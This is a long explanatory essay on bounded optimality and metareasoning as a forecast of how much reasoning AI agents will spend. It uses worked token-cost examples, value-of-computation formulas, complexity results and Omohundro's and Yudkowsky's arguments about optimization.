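# Bounded optimality as a forecast of how AI agents will spend computation

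## What the forecast says and how AI agents pay for thought

Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for agents with limited hardware and time. A perfectly rational agent would take the action with the best expected result, however much calculation that required, and no physical machine can do this. A bounded optimal agent runs the program that does best on average in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware can run. Such a program keeps working on a question only as long as the benefit of more thinking outweighs the time and computation it uses.

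Researchers proposed bounded optimality as a goal for designers, but it can also serve as a forecast. Language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, companies charge for that reasoning, and developers have an incentive to get the same results with less of it. If those pressures are strong and well directed, capable AI agents should end up stopping at about the point where further thought is no longer worth its cost. Someone who knew an agent's task, costs and hardware could then predict much of its behavior from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. If the pressures are weak or badly directed, agents will keep habits from training about how long to think that don't suit any particular task or price.

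The idea descends from Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, who wanted in 1955 to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behavior that real organisms have the information and computing capacity to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates Simon's term "bounded rationality" to 1957. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means looking through the options until one clears a preset threshold and taking it. The statistician I. J. Good had already observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behavior take time and effort to apply. Leonard Savage, another statistician, later pointed out that under the strict theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi ought to compute the digit, even when the computing costs more than the prize. In the 1990s Stuart Russell, working with Eric Wefald and then with Devika Subramanian, made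 weighing the benefits of computation against the time and resources it uses a design problem for machines. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) follows that line of work through to language models.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out working before it answers, and the tokens of that working are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an undated guide from the time of GPT-5.5, puts their number at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. The working ends when the software picks a special token that marks the start of the answer. In the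 ordinary design, no separate component compares the benefit of more reasoning with the computation it would take. Any sensitivity to that tradeoff has to come from the probabilities the model assigns to the end marker and to different ways of continuing, such as trying a new approach or checking the old one a third time. Deciding what to think about and when to stop is called metareasoning.

An AI agent is a model running inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. The model either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user. If it requests a call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead. A single turn can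 contain hundreds of calls. Each query includes the history, so a large file opened early adds to the input of every later step, though the software can reuse much of the earlier computation. Current models also reason between calls, so an agent has to judge well when to end each stretch of reasoning and when to end the task.

Training shapes these habits. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) gives DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, as an example of a system whose training rewarded correct final answers. A pure outcome reward gives the same credit to a right answer after 500 tokens as to one after 50,000. Developers can add a length penalty, which reduces the reward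 as the model uses more tokens, but they have to choose its size and form, and nothing guarantees that it matches what a token costs when the model is later used.

Counting reasoning tokens is also the usual way to measure how much a model thinks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the count a "coarse proxy" but uses it because it is the standard measure and allows comparison with earlier work. The count could become a worse proxy if leading models adopt looped transformers. These networks pass text through the same layers several times before emitting a token, so some of their computation adds nothing to the token count, and a falling count would no longer be good evidence of less thinking. In September 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discussed this design in connection with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, together with rumors that the model hides its reasoning.

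### Who pays for a token

On a metered service, the user pays for reasoning tokens as output but usually cannot read them. OpenAI keeps the raw tokens hidden and warns developers that a response can reach its length limit before any visible text appears, so they may be charged without receiving an answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, an undated guide to the company's Claude models, describes a similar rule under which customers pay for all of the reasoning but see only a summary or nothing. The cost of a task therefore depends on how many tokens the model generates as well as the price per token. For this reason, *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats the effort setting, the prompt and the date of the run as part of what a buyer is buying, along with the model's name.

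*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning to what economists call a credence good, something whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, someone who gets a correct answer after 20,000 reasoning tokens does not know whether 2,000 would have been enough. A firm that runs thousands of similar tasks can exert some pressure against waste by experimenting and comparing bills, but a person with one task mostly cannot.

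Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for the computation. GitHub (2026) gave this as its reason for switching Copilot, its programming assistant, to charges based on token consumption from June 1, 2026. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of longer sessions. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions as heavily subsidized and still the main way that consumers and small businesses pay for AI.

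Billing matters to the forecast because it determines who benefits from cutting wasted computation. A subscriber who pays nothing for extra tokens has little reason to ask for less thinking, apart from the wait, while the provider has a strong reason to reduce it. Under metered billing, the user wants fewer tokens, but the provider earns revenue on each one. Competition should limit how much a provider can profit from unnecessarily long outputs, and a provider short of chips may prefer to serve more customers with shorter answers. Still, cost pressure does not always favor less computation, so it is probably a mistake to treat it as a single force.

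Reasoning uses time and energy as well as money. It delays the answer, and for some uses a late answer is worthless. OpenAI sells both a batch service and a fast mode, so its customers can choose between saving money and saving time. Zhang points out that on shared machines, computation started early for one user can delay another. Energy seldom appears on a user's bill, but data centers run on a limited supply of power, so Megalaa and colleagues discuss how subsidized plans affect a provider's revenue per megawatt. When capacity is full, wasted tokens use up computation that another customer could have used.

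A model does not pay for its own thinking, so the cost can influence its behavior only through training or through its input. One such input is the effort setting, which a user or developer uses to tell the model how much to think. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", in contrast to the hard limit that a developer can place on total output. For developers who find that the model thinks too often, Anthropic also suggests an instruction to use extended thinking only when "it will meaningfully improve answer quality". That is close to an instruction to be bounded optimal, though a model may not be able to follow it.

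### Three strengths of the forecast

People who expect agents to become efficient thinkers may have quite different claims in mind. It helps to separate three, from weakest to strongest:

- (a) Agents will waste less. Overthinking, which means continuing to reason when the expected gain is below the cost, will become rarer. So will underthinking, which means stopping, or dropping a line of thought, when more reasoning would have been worth its cost.
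- (b) Agents' spending will track the marginal value of thought. It will rise with the stakes, meaning how much a right answer is worth to whoever the agent works for, and fall as computation gets more expensive.
- (c) Agents will run nearly the best program their hardware allows.

Claim (a) could come true even if models get no better at judging whether a particular thought is worth computing. For example, a developer could reduce waste by trimming repetition from all of a model's reasoning.

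Claim (b) requires that judgment, or at least behavior that looks like it. Suppose another thousand tokens would cost one cent and raise the chance of a right answer by one percentage point. The extra thinking is worth buying if a right answer is worth more than a dollar. A right answer to a trivia question probably isn't worth that much, but a right answer about a clause in a large contract clearly is. If the price of tokens doubles, the break-even point rises to two dollars, and an agent of the kind (b) describes would stop earlier on questions where a right answer is worth between one and two dollars. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more piece of thinking, minus the cost of that thinking.

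Claim (c) covers much more than when to stop. The best program also chooses good methods, good tools and a good order of work. An agent with a calculator would fall far short of (c) if it did long multiplication by hand, even if it stopped exactly when working by hand was no longer worthwhile.

Claim (c) implies (b) only where stakes and prices vary, the agent can learn what they are, and the gain from adjusting to them outweighs the computation needed to work out the adjustment. Estimating the value of each thought takes computation too, so the best program for a given machine may rely on fixed rules of thumb. If an agent only ever meets one kind of task at one price, the best program might follow a rigid habit. Agents that serve the public do get tasks of very different importance, but it is less clear how often anyone tells them how important each task is.

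Hu and colleagues argue that models learn to balance results against computation as a by-product of learning to reason at length, with no explicit reward for saving computation. Anthropic similarly describes its models as allocating reasoning where they judge it will help. This description comes from the company's own guide, so it is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but it doesn't show how well the allocation matches the value of the thinking.

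### The rival expectation

The rival expectation is that training leaves stable habits that respond only weakly to stakes and price. A model that learned to double-check its answers because this helped on its training problems would also double-check an easy question, such as the capital of France, and would do so about as often for a user who pays ten times as much per token. Some of the habit may be a length bias, a tendency toward longer or shorter output that comes from the training method and not from what the task needs.

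This view is compatible with very capable agents, and with spending that varies a great deal, since "write more when the problem looks hard" is a habit that training could easily instill. The rival view is also compatible with (a), since developers can replace long habits with shorter ones. The disagreement starts at (b). Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways an effort setting might work. It could be an upper limit, under which the model fits its spending to the task, or "a fixed multiplier on computation", which stretches the work on easy and hard tasks alike. The stronger forms of the forecast suggest the limit, and the rival view suggests the multiplier. Someone who held the rival view would also predict an agent's behavior by looking at its training and past conduct before asking what its users stand to gain.

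### What would tell them apart

Both sides expect longer reasoning on harder problems, so observing it will not settle the question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes recognizing that a problem is hard from deciding how much more work to put into it. Two agents could agree on which problems are hard but give up at very different points. Another hour may be worthwhile on one hard problem because progress looks likely, but not on an equally hard one that the agent has no real prospect of solving.

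A better test keeps the model, the problem and the effort setting the same, changes only the value of a right answer or the price of a token, and tells the agent both. If (b) is correct, the agent should use more tokens when the stakes rise and fewer when the price rises, mainly on problems where more thinking could improve its answer. On a problem it is already certain to get right, a thousandfold increase in the stakes should change little. If the rival view is correct, token use will hardly change, or it will change by a similar proportion on every problem. An uneven response would be better evidence for (b) than a change in token use alone, because a model might simply have learned that words like "crucial" call for longer working, and it would then lengthen its reasoning on easy, hard and hopeless problems alike.

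To apply this test, experimenters need to know where extra thinking helps. They can find out by randomly assigning reasoning budgets to attempts at the same problems. Comparing a model's long and short attempts without assigned budgets would not show this, since an attempt may be long because it is going badly.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes an experiment with some of these features. It adds a message about competition and a bonus to the prompt ("your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success") and compares the effect with that of directly assigning high-value tasks to a larger and more expensive model. This separates the effect of talking about stakes from the effect of additional computing resources. The message is an imperfect test of (b), though, because it describes an invented reward for the agent, whereas the stakes in the forecast belong to the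 user. A closer test would state the dollar value of a right answer and the price of a thousand tokens, and vary each over a wide range.

Even then, a model that ignores announced stakes may have good reason to, if prompts in its training often exaggerated them. The time scale also matters. Suppose computation becomes scarce, and developers respond by training the next generation of models to write less. Later models would then use less computation when it was scarcer, as (b) predicts, although no single model had changed its behavior. Claim (b) could therefore hold across a series of models without holding for any one of them, and predicting what a particular agent will do tomorrow requires it to hold for that agent.

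## The value of a computation and the best program for a machine

Russell and Wefald gave a formula for the value of computation in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. It compares the action an agent would take now with the action it might take after one more computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turn it into a training reward and write it in a form equivalent to this one:

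VOC(c, b) = E[ max EU(a | b′) ] − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC is the value of computation, c is a computation the agent could do next, and b is its current beliefs. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given those beliefs, so the middle term is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. The first term is the expected utility of the action that would look best after the agent does c, which would change its beliefs from b to b′. The agent can't know the result of c in advance, so E averages over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The last term is the time, money or energy that c uses, in the same units as the utilities.

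The stopping rule in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) follows directly. The agent keeps doing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

Under this formula, a computation has a benefit only if it might change what the agent does. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes one chapter of the book, defines the benefit as the utility of the action the agent would choose after the computation minus the utility of the action it would have taken anyway. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in an answer, and a second check could at worst reduce that to 70%. The agent will give the same answer whatever the result, so the check uses computation without any benefit. The check could be worthwhile if the agent had another option, such as referring the question to a person, that it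 would prefer at 70% confidence but not at 90%.

Liu also describes the common simplification that a computation's cost depends only on how long it takes. This suits an agent that pays by the token, but it works less well when the situation changes while the agent is thinking. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a drone that gravity keeps pulling down while it plans.

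### A worked example

Suppose an agent gets a question right with probability 0.9 − 0.5·exp(−n/2) after n thousand reasoning tokens, and a thousand tokens cost $0.04. These are illustrative numbers. Without any reasoning the agent is right 40% of the time. The early tokens help a lot, and accuracy levels off near 90%. If a right answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing, the expected net value is

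V·(0.9 − 0.5·exp(−n/2)) − 0.04·n

After n thousand tokens, the value is rising by 0.25·V·exp(−n/2) dollars per thousand tokens. The agent should stop when this rate falls to the price of $0.04 per thousand tokens, which happens at n = 2·ln(V/0.16).

| Value of a right answer | Price per 1,000 tokens | Tokens used | Accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.04 | 0 | 40% | $0.40 |
| $1 | $0.04 | 3,670 (best) | 82% | $0.67 |
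| $1 | $0.04 | 20,000 | 90% | $0.10 |
| $1 | $0.08 | 2,280 (best) | 74% | $0.56 |
| $10 | $0.04 | 8,270 (best) | 89% | $8.59 |

On the $1 question, the first 3,670 tokens cost about 15 cents and add 42 percentage points of accuracy. Continuing to 20,000 tokens costs another 65 cents and adds 8 points, worth 8 cents. An agent that uses all 20,000 tokens is right more often than one that stops at 3,670, the best stopping point, but after token costs it does worse than if it had answered immediately.

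The best amount of thinking grows slowly with the stakes. On this curve, multiplying the value of a right answer by ten adds about 4,600 tokens, whatever the starting value, and doubling the price removes about 1,390. An experimenter who raised the stakes from $1 to $10 should therefore expect a well-adjusted agent to use a little more than twice as many tokens, and shouldn't consider it a failure if the agent doesn't use ten times as many. When a right answer is worth less than 16 cents, the agent should not reason at all. The best amount of thinking depends only on the ratio of stakes to price, so an observer who knew the curve and the price could in principle infer the stakes from the agent's token use.

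The net value also changes little near the best stopping point, so an agent can use noticeably more or fewer tokens than is optimal and lose little money. On the $1 question, using anywhere from 2,500 to 5,000 tokens gives a net value within two cents of the maximum.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, solved a model of the same form. They were motivated by the case of a clinician choosing a treatment while delay harms the patient. In one of their numerical examples, doubling the penalty for delay reduced the ideal thinking time by about three quarters, from 9.16 seconds to 2.23. Doubling the price in the example above cuts thinking by 38% on the $1 question and by 17% on the $10 question. A price increase should cut thinking by the largest proportion where thinking was barely worth its cost to begin with. This gives experimenters a more specific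 pattern to look for than "uses less computation when tokens cost more".

### The trouble with looking one step ahead

The smooth curve makes it easy to decide when to stop, because each token adds less than the one before. Horvitz and Breese note that if the benefit always flattens out like this and the cost never does, the net benefit has only one peak. Real problems often don't have that shape, and the formula can then go wrong because it values a computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterward.

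An agent is choosing between two suppliers. Supplier A would save $100. Supplier B would save $180 if two claims about it are both true, and nothing otherwise. Each claim has an independent 50% chance of being true, and checking one costs $5. B's expected saving is $45, and confirming one claim would raise it only to $90, so a single check can't change the choice. Its value is −$5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead picks A without checking anything. A better plan is to check one claim and, if it is true, check the other. This costs $7.50 on average and has a 25% chance of gaining an extra $80, so its net value is $12.50.

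Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, the optimal policy also computes. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early, and it often stops much too early. Its decision to stop can be trusted only if it would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to. The supplier example fails this condition because, after one confirmed claim, the rule would favor checking the other.

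The remedy is to count the later computations too. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the total penalty for the computations in the whole sequence. This gives the right answer for the supplier, but the agent now has to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. In a reasoning model, a single token almost never changes the final answer, so a one-step rule applied token by token would stop nearly every derivation before it began. A usable rule has to apply to larger pieces of work, such as trying a method or checking a result.

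Looking one step ahead can still work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the assumption "untenable in general", yet their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method. Russell's later version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta program that searched six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the count of positions leaves out the time the program spent deciding which ones to examine.

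An agent with an optimal policy will sometimes think for a very long time, but Hay and colleagues showed that its average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the $1 question above, perfect information would raise the chance of a right answer from 40% to 100%, which is worth 60 cents. At 4 cents per thousand tokens, the limit is an average of 15,000 tokens. Averaging 20,000 tokens on such questions is therefore wasteful, whatever the shape of the accuracy curve.

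But the limit applies only to the average. Suppose an agent runs simulations to find out whether an uncertain option is better than a familiar one, and a success followed by a failure leaves it as unsure as it was at the start. If another simulation was worth running then, it is worth running now, because the computation already used can't be recovered. This can happen any number of times in a row, so an optimal agent may end up using more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. One very long run is therefore weak evidence of overthinking, and a high average over many similar problems is much better evidence.

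### Why deciding how long to think is costly

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent could consider whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth considering, and so on indefinitely. Lin encountered this regress when analyzing agents that choose at every moment between planning and acting. Lin proved that making this choice optimally takes at most polynomially more computation than planning alone, but the extra work is large enough that the agent must then divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan, which is another problem of the same kind. Setting up the problem may also require running the planner until it finishes, which leaves no planning time to save. According to *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024), the metareasoning problem is always at least as hard as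 the problem underneath it, and often harder.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, showed that the choice can be NP-hard even in very simple settings. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The time that known methods need to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, at least in the worst cases.

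One problem Conitzer and Sandholm studied is how to divide computing time between tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it can predict exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. The best plan spends three hours on the first city and two on the second, and saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan spends all of them on the third city, which previously got none, and saves 4 units. They proved that finding the best division is NP-hard in general, even with perfect predictions.

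The difficulty disappears if each extra hour on a task always helps less than the hour before. They argue that returns tend to diminish, but usually not throughout. An algorithm may need a setup phase that produces no improvement, or it may get stuck and then progress again after switching methods. Reasoning on a hard math problem plausibly follows the same pattern, with a long stretch of failed attempts before one approach works.

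The problem is also NP-hard when the agent has to choose which of several options to investigate, even if it can investigate each one only once. In a third setting, a robot reaches a gap in the floor and must find out whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. The best first step depends on how many steps will follow, which is the same difficulty the one-step rule has with suppliers. The general form of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which is an even harder class.

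These results cover worst cases and exact solutions, so they don't rule out methods that are usually fast or nearly optimal. They also assume a fixed budget of thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm left for future research the case where thinking has a price, which is closer to a commercial AI agent's situation. They say they don't mean their results as an argument against metareasoning, but the results do count against a literal reading of the forecast, in which an agent works out the best use of every token as it goes.

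In practice the regress ends when an agent uses some procedure without first asking whether it is worth running. Lin's approximate method estimates the benefit of one more step of planning, and repeats the estimate at every step. Horvitz and Breese derived a formula for the stopping time in advance, so their agent only has to plug in a few numbers, which they assumed takes a constant hundredth of a second. They also modeled agents that can plan first so that they work faster afterward. In one version of that model, the best planning time shrinks as delay becomes more harmful, and when delay is harmful enough, the agent should start working without planning.

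### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, dealt with the regress by changing what the designer optimizes. Earlier theories looked for the best action, or for the best sequence of computations leading up to an action. Russell and Subramanian looked for the best program:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, L_M is the finite set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility when M runs program l in those environments, and argmax gives the program with the highest average. V already includes any utility lost to time spent thinking, because time passes in the environment while the program runs. This also covers time spent deciding how long to think, so there is no further level of reasoning to optimize.

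Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move but run out of time. Eight megabytes can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected results against a given set of opponents. Some program can therefore always meet this standard, even though nobody knows which one.

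The designer or the training process has to find the program, and the definition excludes that search from the agent's own computation. The regress therefore doesn't arise while the agent is working, but the search still has to find a good program among an astronomical number of candidates.

Russell and Subramanian thought the strict definition was too demanding to support many general results, and proposed a looser one called asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l qualifies if there is some constant k for which

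V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E), for every program l′

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, given a machine that is faster by a constant factor, the program does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. A worst-case form compares the programs' worst results in environments above some level of complexity.

This target is more realistic because the best program can depend on trivial details, such as whether a chip doubles a number by multiplying it or by shifting its digits. Computer scientists compare algorithms in a similar way, caring much more about how running time grows with the size of the problem than about a constant factor. A training process is very unlikely to find the single best program for a machine, but it might find one that takes the right general approach and wastes a moderate amount of computation.

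The looser standard also lets one program handle many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian construct it by running a program designed for a very short deadline, then one designed for twice as long, then four times as long, and so on. If each program is the best for its deadline, a machine four times faster makes up for the repeated work, because at any moment it will have finished a program designed for a deadline at least that late. When there is no deadline but delay makes the result less valuable, the combined program has no rule for when to stop. Even on a faster machine, the designer has to supply a target quality that depends on how quickly the value falls, much like the threshold in Simon's satisficing.

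Asymptotic bounded optimality alone gives a poor forecast of token counts, because an agent could meet that standard and still overspend persistently. An agent that repeats itself, and so needs four tokens for every token of useful reasoning, can meet the standard with k equal to 4. But at the original price, its best option on the $1 question is to stop after about 3,570 tokens, with 58% accuracy and a net value of $0.44 instead of $0.67.

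### When a fixed habit is the best program

A bounded optimal agent need not calculate the value of computation. Russell and Subramanian show this for a simple machine that has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and an expected quality q. If each unit of time reduces utility by c, the best program always runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. The designer weighs quality against time once, in advance, and the agent runs the chosen procedure.

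Their theorem compares only fixed sequences of procedures, so it doesn't show that a habit beats a program that adapts to each question. The earlier example shows when it would. Suppose half of an agent's questions are worth $1 and half are worth $10. With a fixed habit, the best choice is to spend about 7,070 tokens on every question, for an average net value of $4.59. An agent that knew each question's value and stopped at the right point would average $4.63. The difference of about 4.4 cents per question buys about 1,100 tokens, so the fixed habit is better if working out a question's value takes more than that.

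This calculation also shows when habits stop being optimal. If the prompt states what a question is worth, an agent should be able to take that into account in far fewer than 1,100 tokens. Adapting also gains more when the stakes vary more. If half the questions are worth 10 cents and half are worth $100, adapting gains about 22 cents per question, nearly all of it from not thinking about the 10-cent ones. Spending the same amount on everything therefore doesn't show whether an agent is close to bounded optimal.

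Russell and Subramanian also proved that a learner can get close to the best program from experience. With high probability, it falls short by at most the error in the procedures it has learned plus twice the error in its estimates of their quality. The proof covers a favorable case, in which the agent meets separate problems from an unchanging source and already knows the running times and the pattern of deadlines. Still, it shows that an agent can learn a nearly optimal program without representing the tradeoff that makes the program good.

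### How the best program changes

Which program is boundedly optimal depends on the machine, the environment and the utility function. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads postal codes and sends letters to the right bins. When each letter has a known deadline, the best program runs the single most accurate procedure that will finish in time. When the next letter may arrive at any moment, a sequence of procedures does better, with quick ones first so that some answer is always ready. In their simulations, the best sequence outperformed the best single procedure by about 7% at a rate of six letters a minute, and its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

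Zhang gives a small example in which both the timing of information and the amount of computation matter. A system receives a text in four parts over a few seconds and has to answer a question about it shortly after the text ends. If the question comes first, the system uses the least computation by counting only what it needs for the answer as the text arrives. If the question comes last, counting then would take too long, so the system does better to build a general index while it waits. The index needs 3.25 seconds of processing, so the system can build it if it has 3.5 seconds available but not if it has 2.75. With only 2.75 seconds, its best option for a late question is to guess the question in advance, which works 60% of the time in Zhang's example. Zhang compares only a short list of strategies, but the best one is different in each of these three cases, even though the task and the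 finished text are the same.

Price changes may be the most common case for commercial agents. Suppose training has produced an agent that spends 3,670 tokens on every $1 question, which is ideal at 4 cents per thousand tokens. If the price falls to 0.4 cents, the best program would use about 8,270 tokens, and the unchanged agent earns about 5 cents less per question than it could. If the price rises to 40 cents, the best program answers immediately and nets 40 cents per question, while the unchanged agent loses 65 cents. An agent that was bounded optimal at release can therefore become a poor one without changing, and the loss is much larger when computation becomes more expensive than when it becomes cheaper.

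## Why strong optimization is expected to remove wasted thought

Russell and Subramanian left finding the best program to a designer or a training process. People who expect convergence think that strong enough pressure will produce something close to that program, whether the pressure comes from engineers, competition or an agent's efforts to improve itself. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known arguments for this view years before reasoning models existed. Both were mainly concerned with whether powerful agents would choose consistently, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to how long an agent thinks.

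### Omohundro's forecast

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) starts with the design of a missile defense system. Israel's Iron Dome fires two missiles at each target, and each missile costs $50,000. Many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and would land harmlessly in a field, so the control system has to weigh the expected harm from a rocket against the cost of stopping it. If no utility function fits a system's choices, the system must sometimes behave inconsistently. Because lives are at stake, designers have a strong motive to avoid this inconsistency, so they will try to build a system that maximizes expected utility.

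Real systems can only approximate expected utility maximization. With S possible observations, A possible actions and N time steps, the direct calculation takes on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ steps, or about 10²¹ when all three are ten. Omohundro therefore considers "rationally shaped" systems. A shaper, such as an engineer or a company, has a utility function and beliefs about the environment. From a class of systems with limited computing resources, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. This is very close to Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program for a machine.

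The best design changes as resources grow. Slides by Omohundro from 2011 give this order:

| Design | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing, such as moving left when food is always on the left |
| Stimulus-response | Looks up an action for each observation |
| Simple learning | Estimates a few unknowns, such as which of two levers pays more often, then acts on them |
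| Episodic memory | Also stores and uses particular past experiences |
| Deliberation | Builds models of the world and reasons about them |
| Meta-reasoning | Also manages its own reasoning, including its time |
| Self-improvement | Models and redesigns itself |
| Full rationality | Computes the best action exactly |

Meta-reasoning comes late in this order because an agent with very little computation does better using all of it on the task. This fits the earlier result that a fixed habit can be the best program. The agents that most need to save computation may therefore be the least able to judge carefully when to stop.

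Omohundro expects systems that can improve themselves to move toward the best design. The abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) presents as a result that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work in economics and allocate computation by a universal principle. Under that principle, an extra unit of a resource should add the same expected utility wherever the system uses it. An agent that followed it would satisfy claim (b), that spending tracks the marginal value of thought. The 2011 slides go further, offering the conjecture that minds able to improve themselves will end up close to the best rational mind their computing resources allow, which is essentially claim (c).

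The order of designs doesn't by itself support the conjecture, because it describes what a fully rational shaper would build, and no developer or training process is fully rational. The conjecture also concerns minds that rewrite themselves, which, according to the slides, don't exist yet. A language model in ordinary use doesn't change its own weights, so for now any convergence must come mainly from the developers who train its successors, perhaps with help from current models.

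### Why predictable lapses should disappear

*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky's 2015 article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent whose preferences run in a circle. It prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city it prefers to its current one. If it starts in Berkeley, after three rides it is back there and has lost $150. If the agent has some use for money, it would have done better to stay in Berkeley, regardless of which city is best.

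Nobody needs to know any decision theory to correct this. The agent or its programmers might notice that it keeps losing money, or a training process might select versions that stay at home. Yudkowsky therefore expects almost any strong and general pressure to remove the loop, as long as the fix is available "at a reasonable computational cost".

He includes that condition because no agent with limited computation can be perfectly consistent. Suppose B is a lemma that makes theorem A much easier to prove. If someone asks how probable A is, the agent might give a low probability. If the person then asks how probable it is that A and B are both true, the agent sees how B helps prove A and gives a higher probability, even though A and B can't be more probable together than A is alone. The agent thought more about the problem between the two answers but received no new evidence.

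Yudkowsky's thesis covers only lapses that people can foresee, so subtler mistakes may remain. The agent should have enough computation to predict any lapse that a person can predict. A lapse big enough for people to care about should also hurt the agent's performance enough to be worth removing.

The closest thing to the taxi loop in reasoning is an agent that switches from one answer to another and back, paying for the tokens but learning nothing. An observer often can't identify such loops, because considering the second answer may have had a good chance of changing the decision. The clearest waste is the kind a person can predict from the question alone, such as spending thousands of tokens to add two small numbers. If Yudkowsky is right, this should disappear first. His argument gives much less reason to expect that an agent will stop at 3,670 tokens instead of 5,000 on the $1 question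 from the worked example, because nobody could predict that 5,000 was too many without knowing the accuracy curve. It therefore supports claim (a), that agents will waste less, much better than it supports (b) or (c).

Yudkowsky's Arbital article names several ways in which the argument could fail:

- A process could be strong enough to produce an advanced agent and still be certain to overlook some particular inconsistency. The agent would also have to tolerate the inconsistency, or it would remove it itself.
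- Some predictable inconsistencies may do the agent no harm, so that removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation.
- An agent might still fail to look coherent after losing every harmful lapse that people can see.
- Some unusual designs may escape the argument, and there may be an undiscovered alternative to probability theory and decision theory that works better.
- A powerful agent may not have gone through enough optimization. Someone might run known algorithms on a great deal of hardware and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself.

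For wasted thought, the most serious possibility is that training doesn't account for the compute used, because a training process that rewards only right answers does not penalize extra tokens at all.

A companion article by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, argues that the practical ways of building powerful agents involve strong optimization, and that such agents would also optimize themselves. In an online discussion, a reader quoted Yudkowsky's probability for the thesis as 75%, but the text as updated in November 2025 gives no figure, so the number is second-hand. It would also be hard to use, because the article doesn't define "strong" or "general" precisely. Another participant in that discussion, who took the thesis to mean only that nobody will stumble on a powerful agent by accident, put it above 95%. The forecast about computation depends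 on the optimization being general, because developers could optimize an agent heavily for accuracy and hardly at all for saving computation.

### Some pressure, but no guarantee

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a simplified version of these arguments, the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility because other agents could otherwise exploit it. He concludes that this argument fails, though he thinks weaker versions may succeed.

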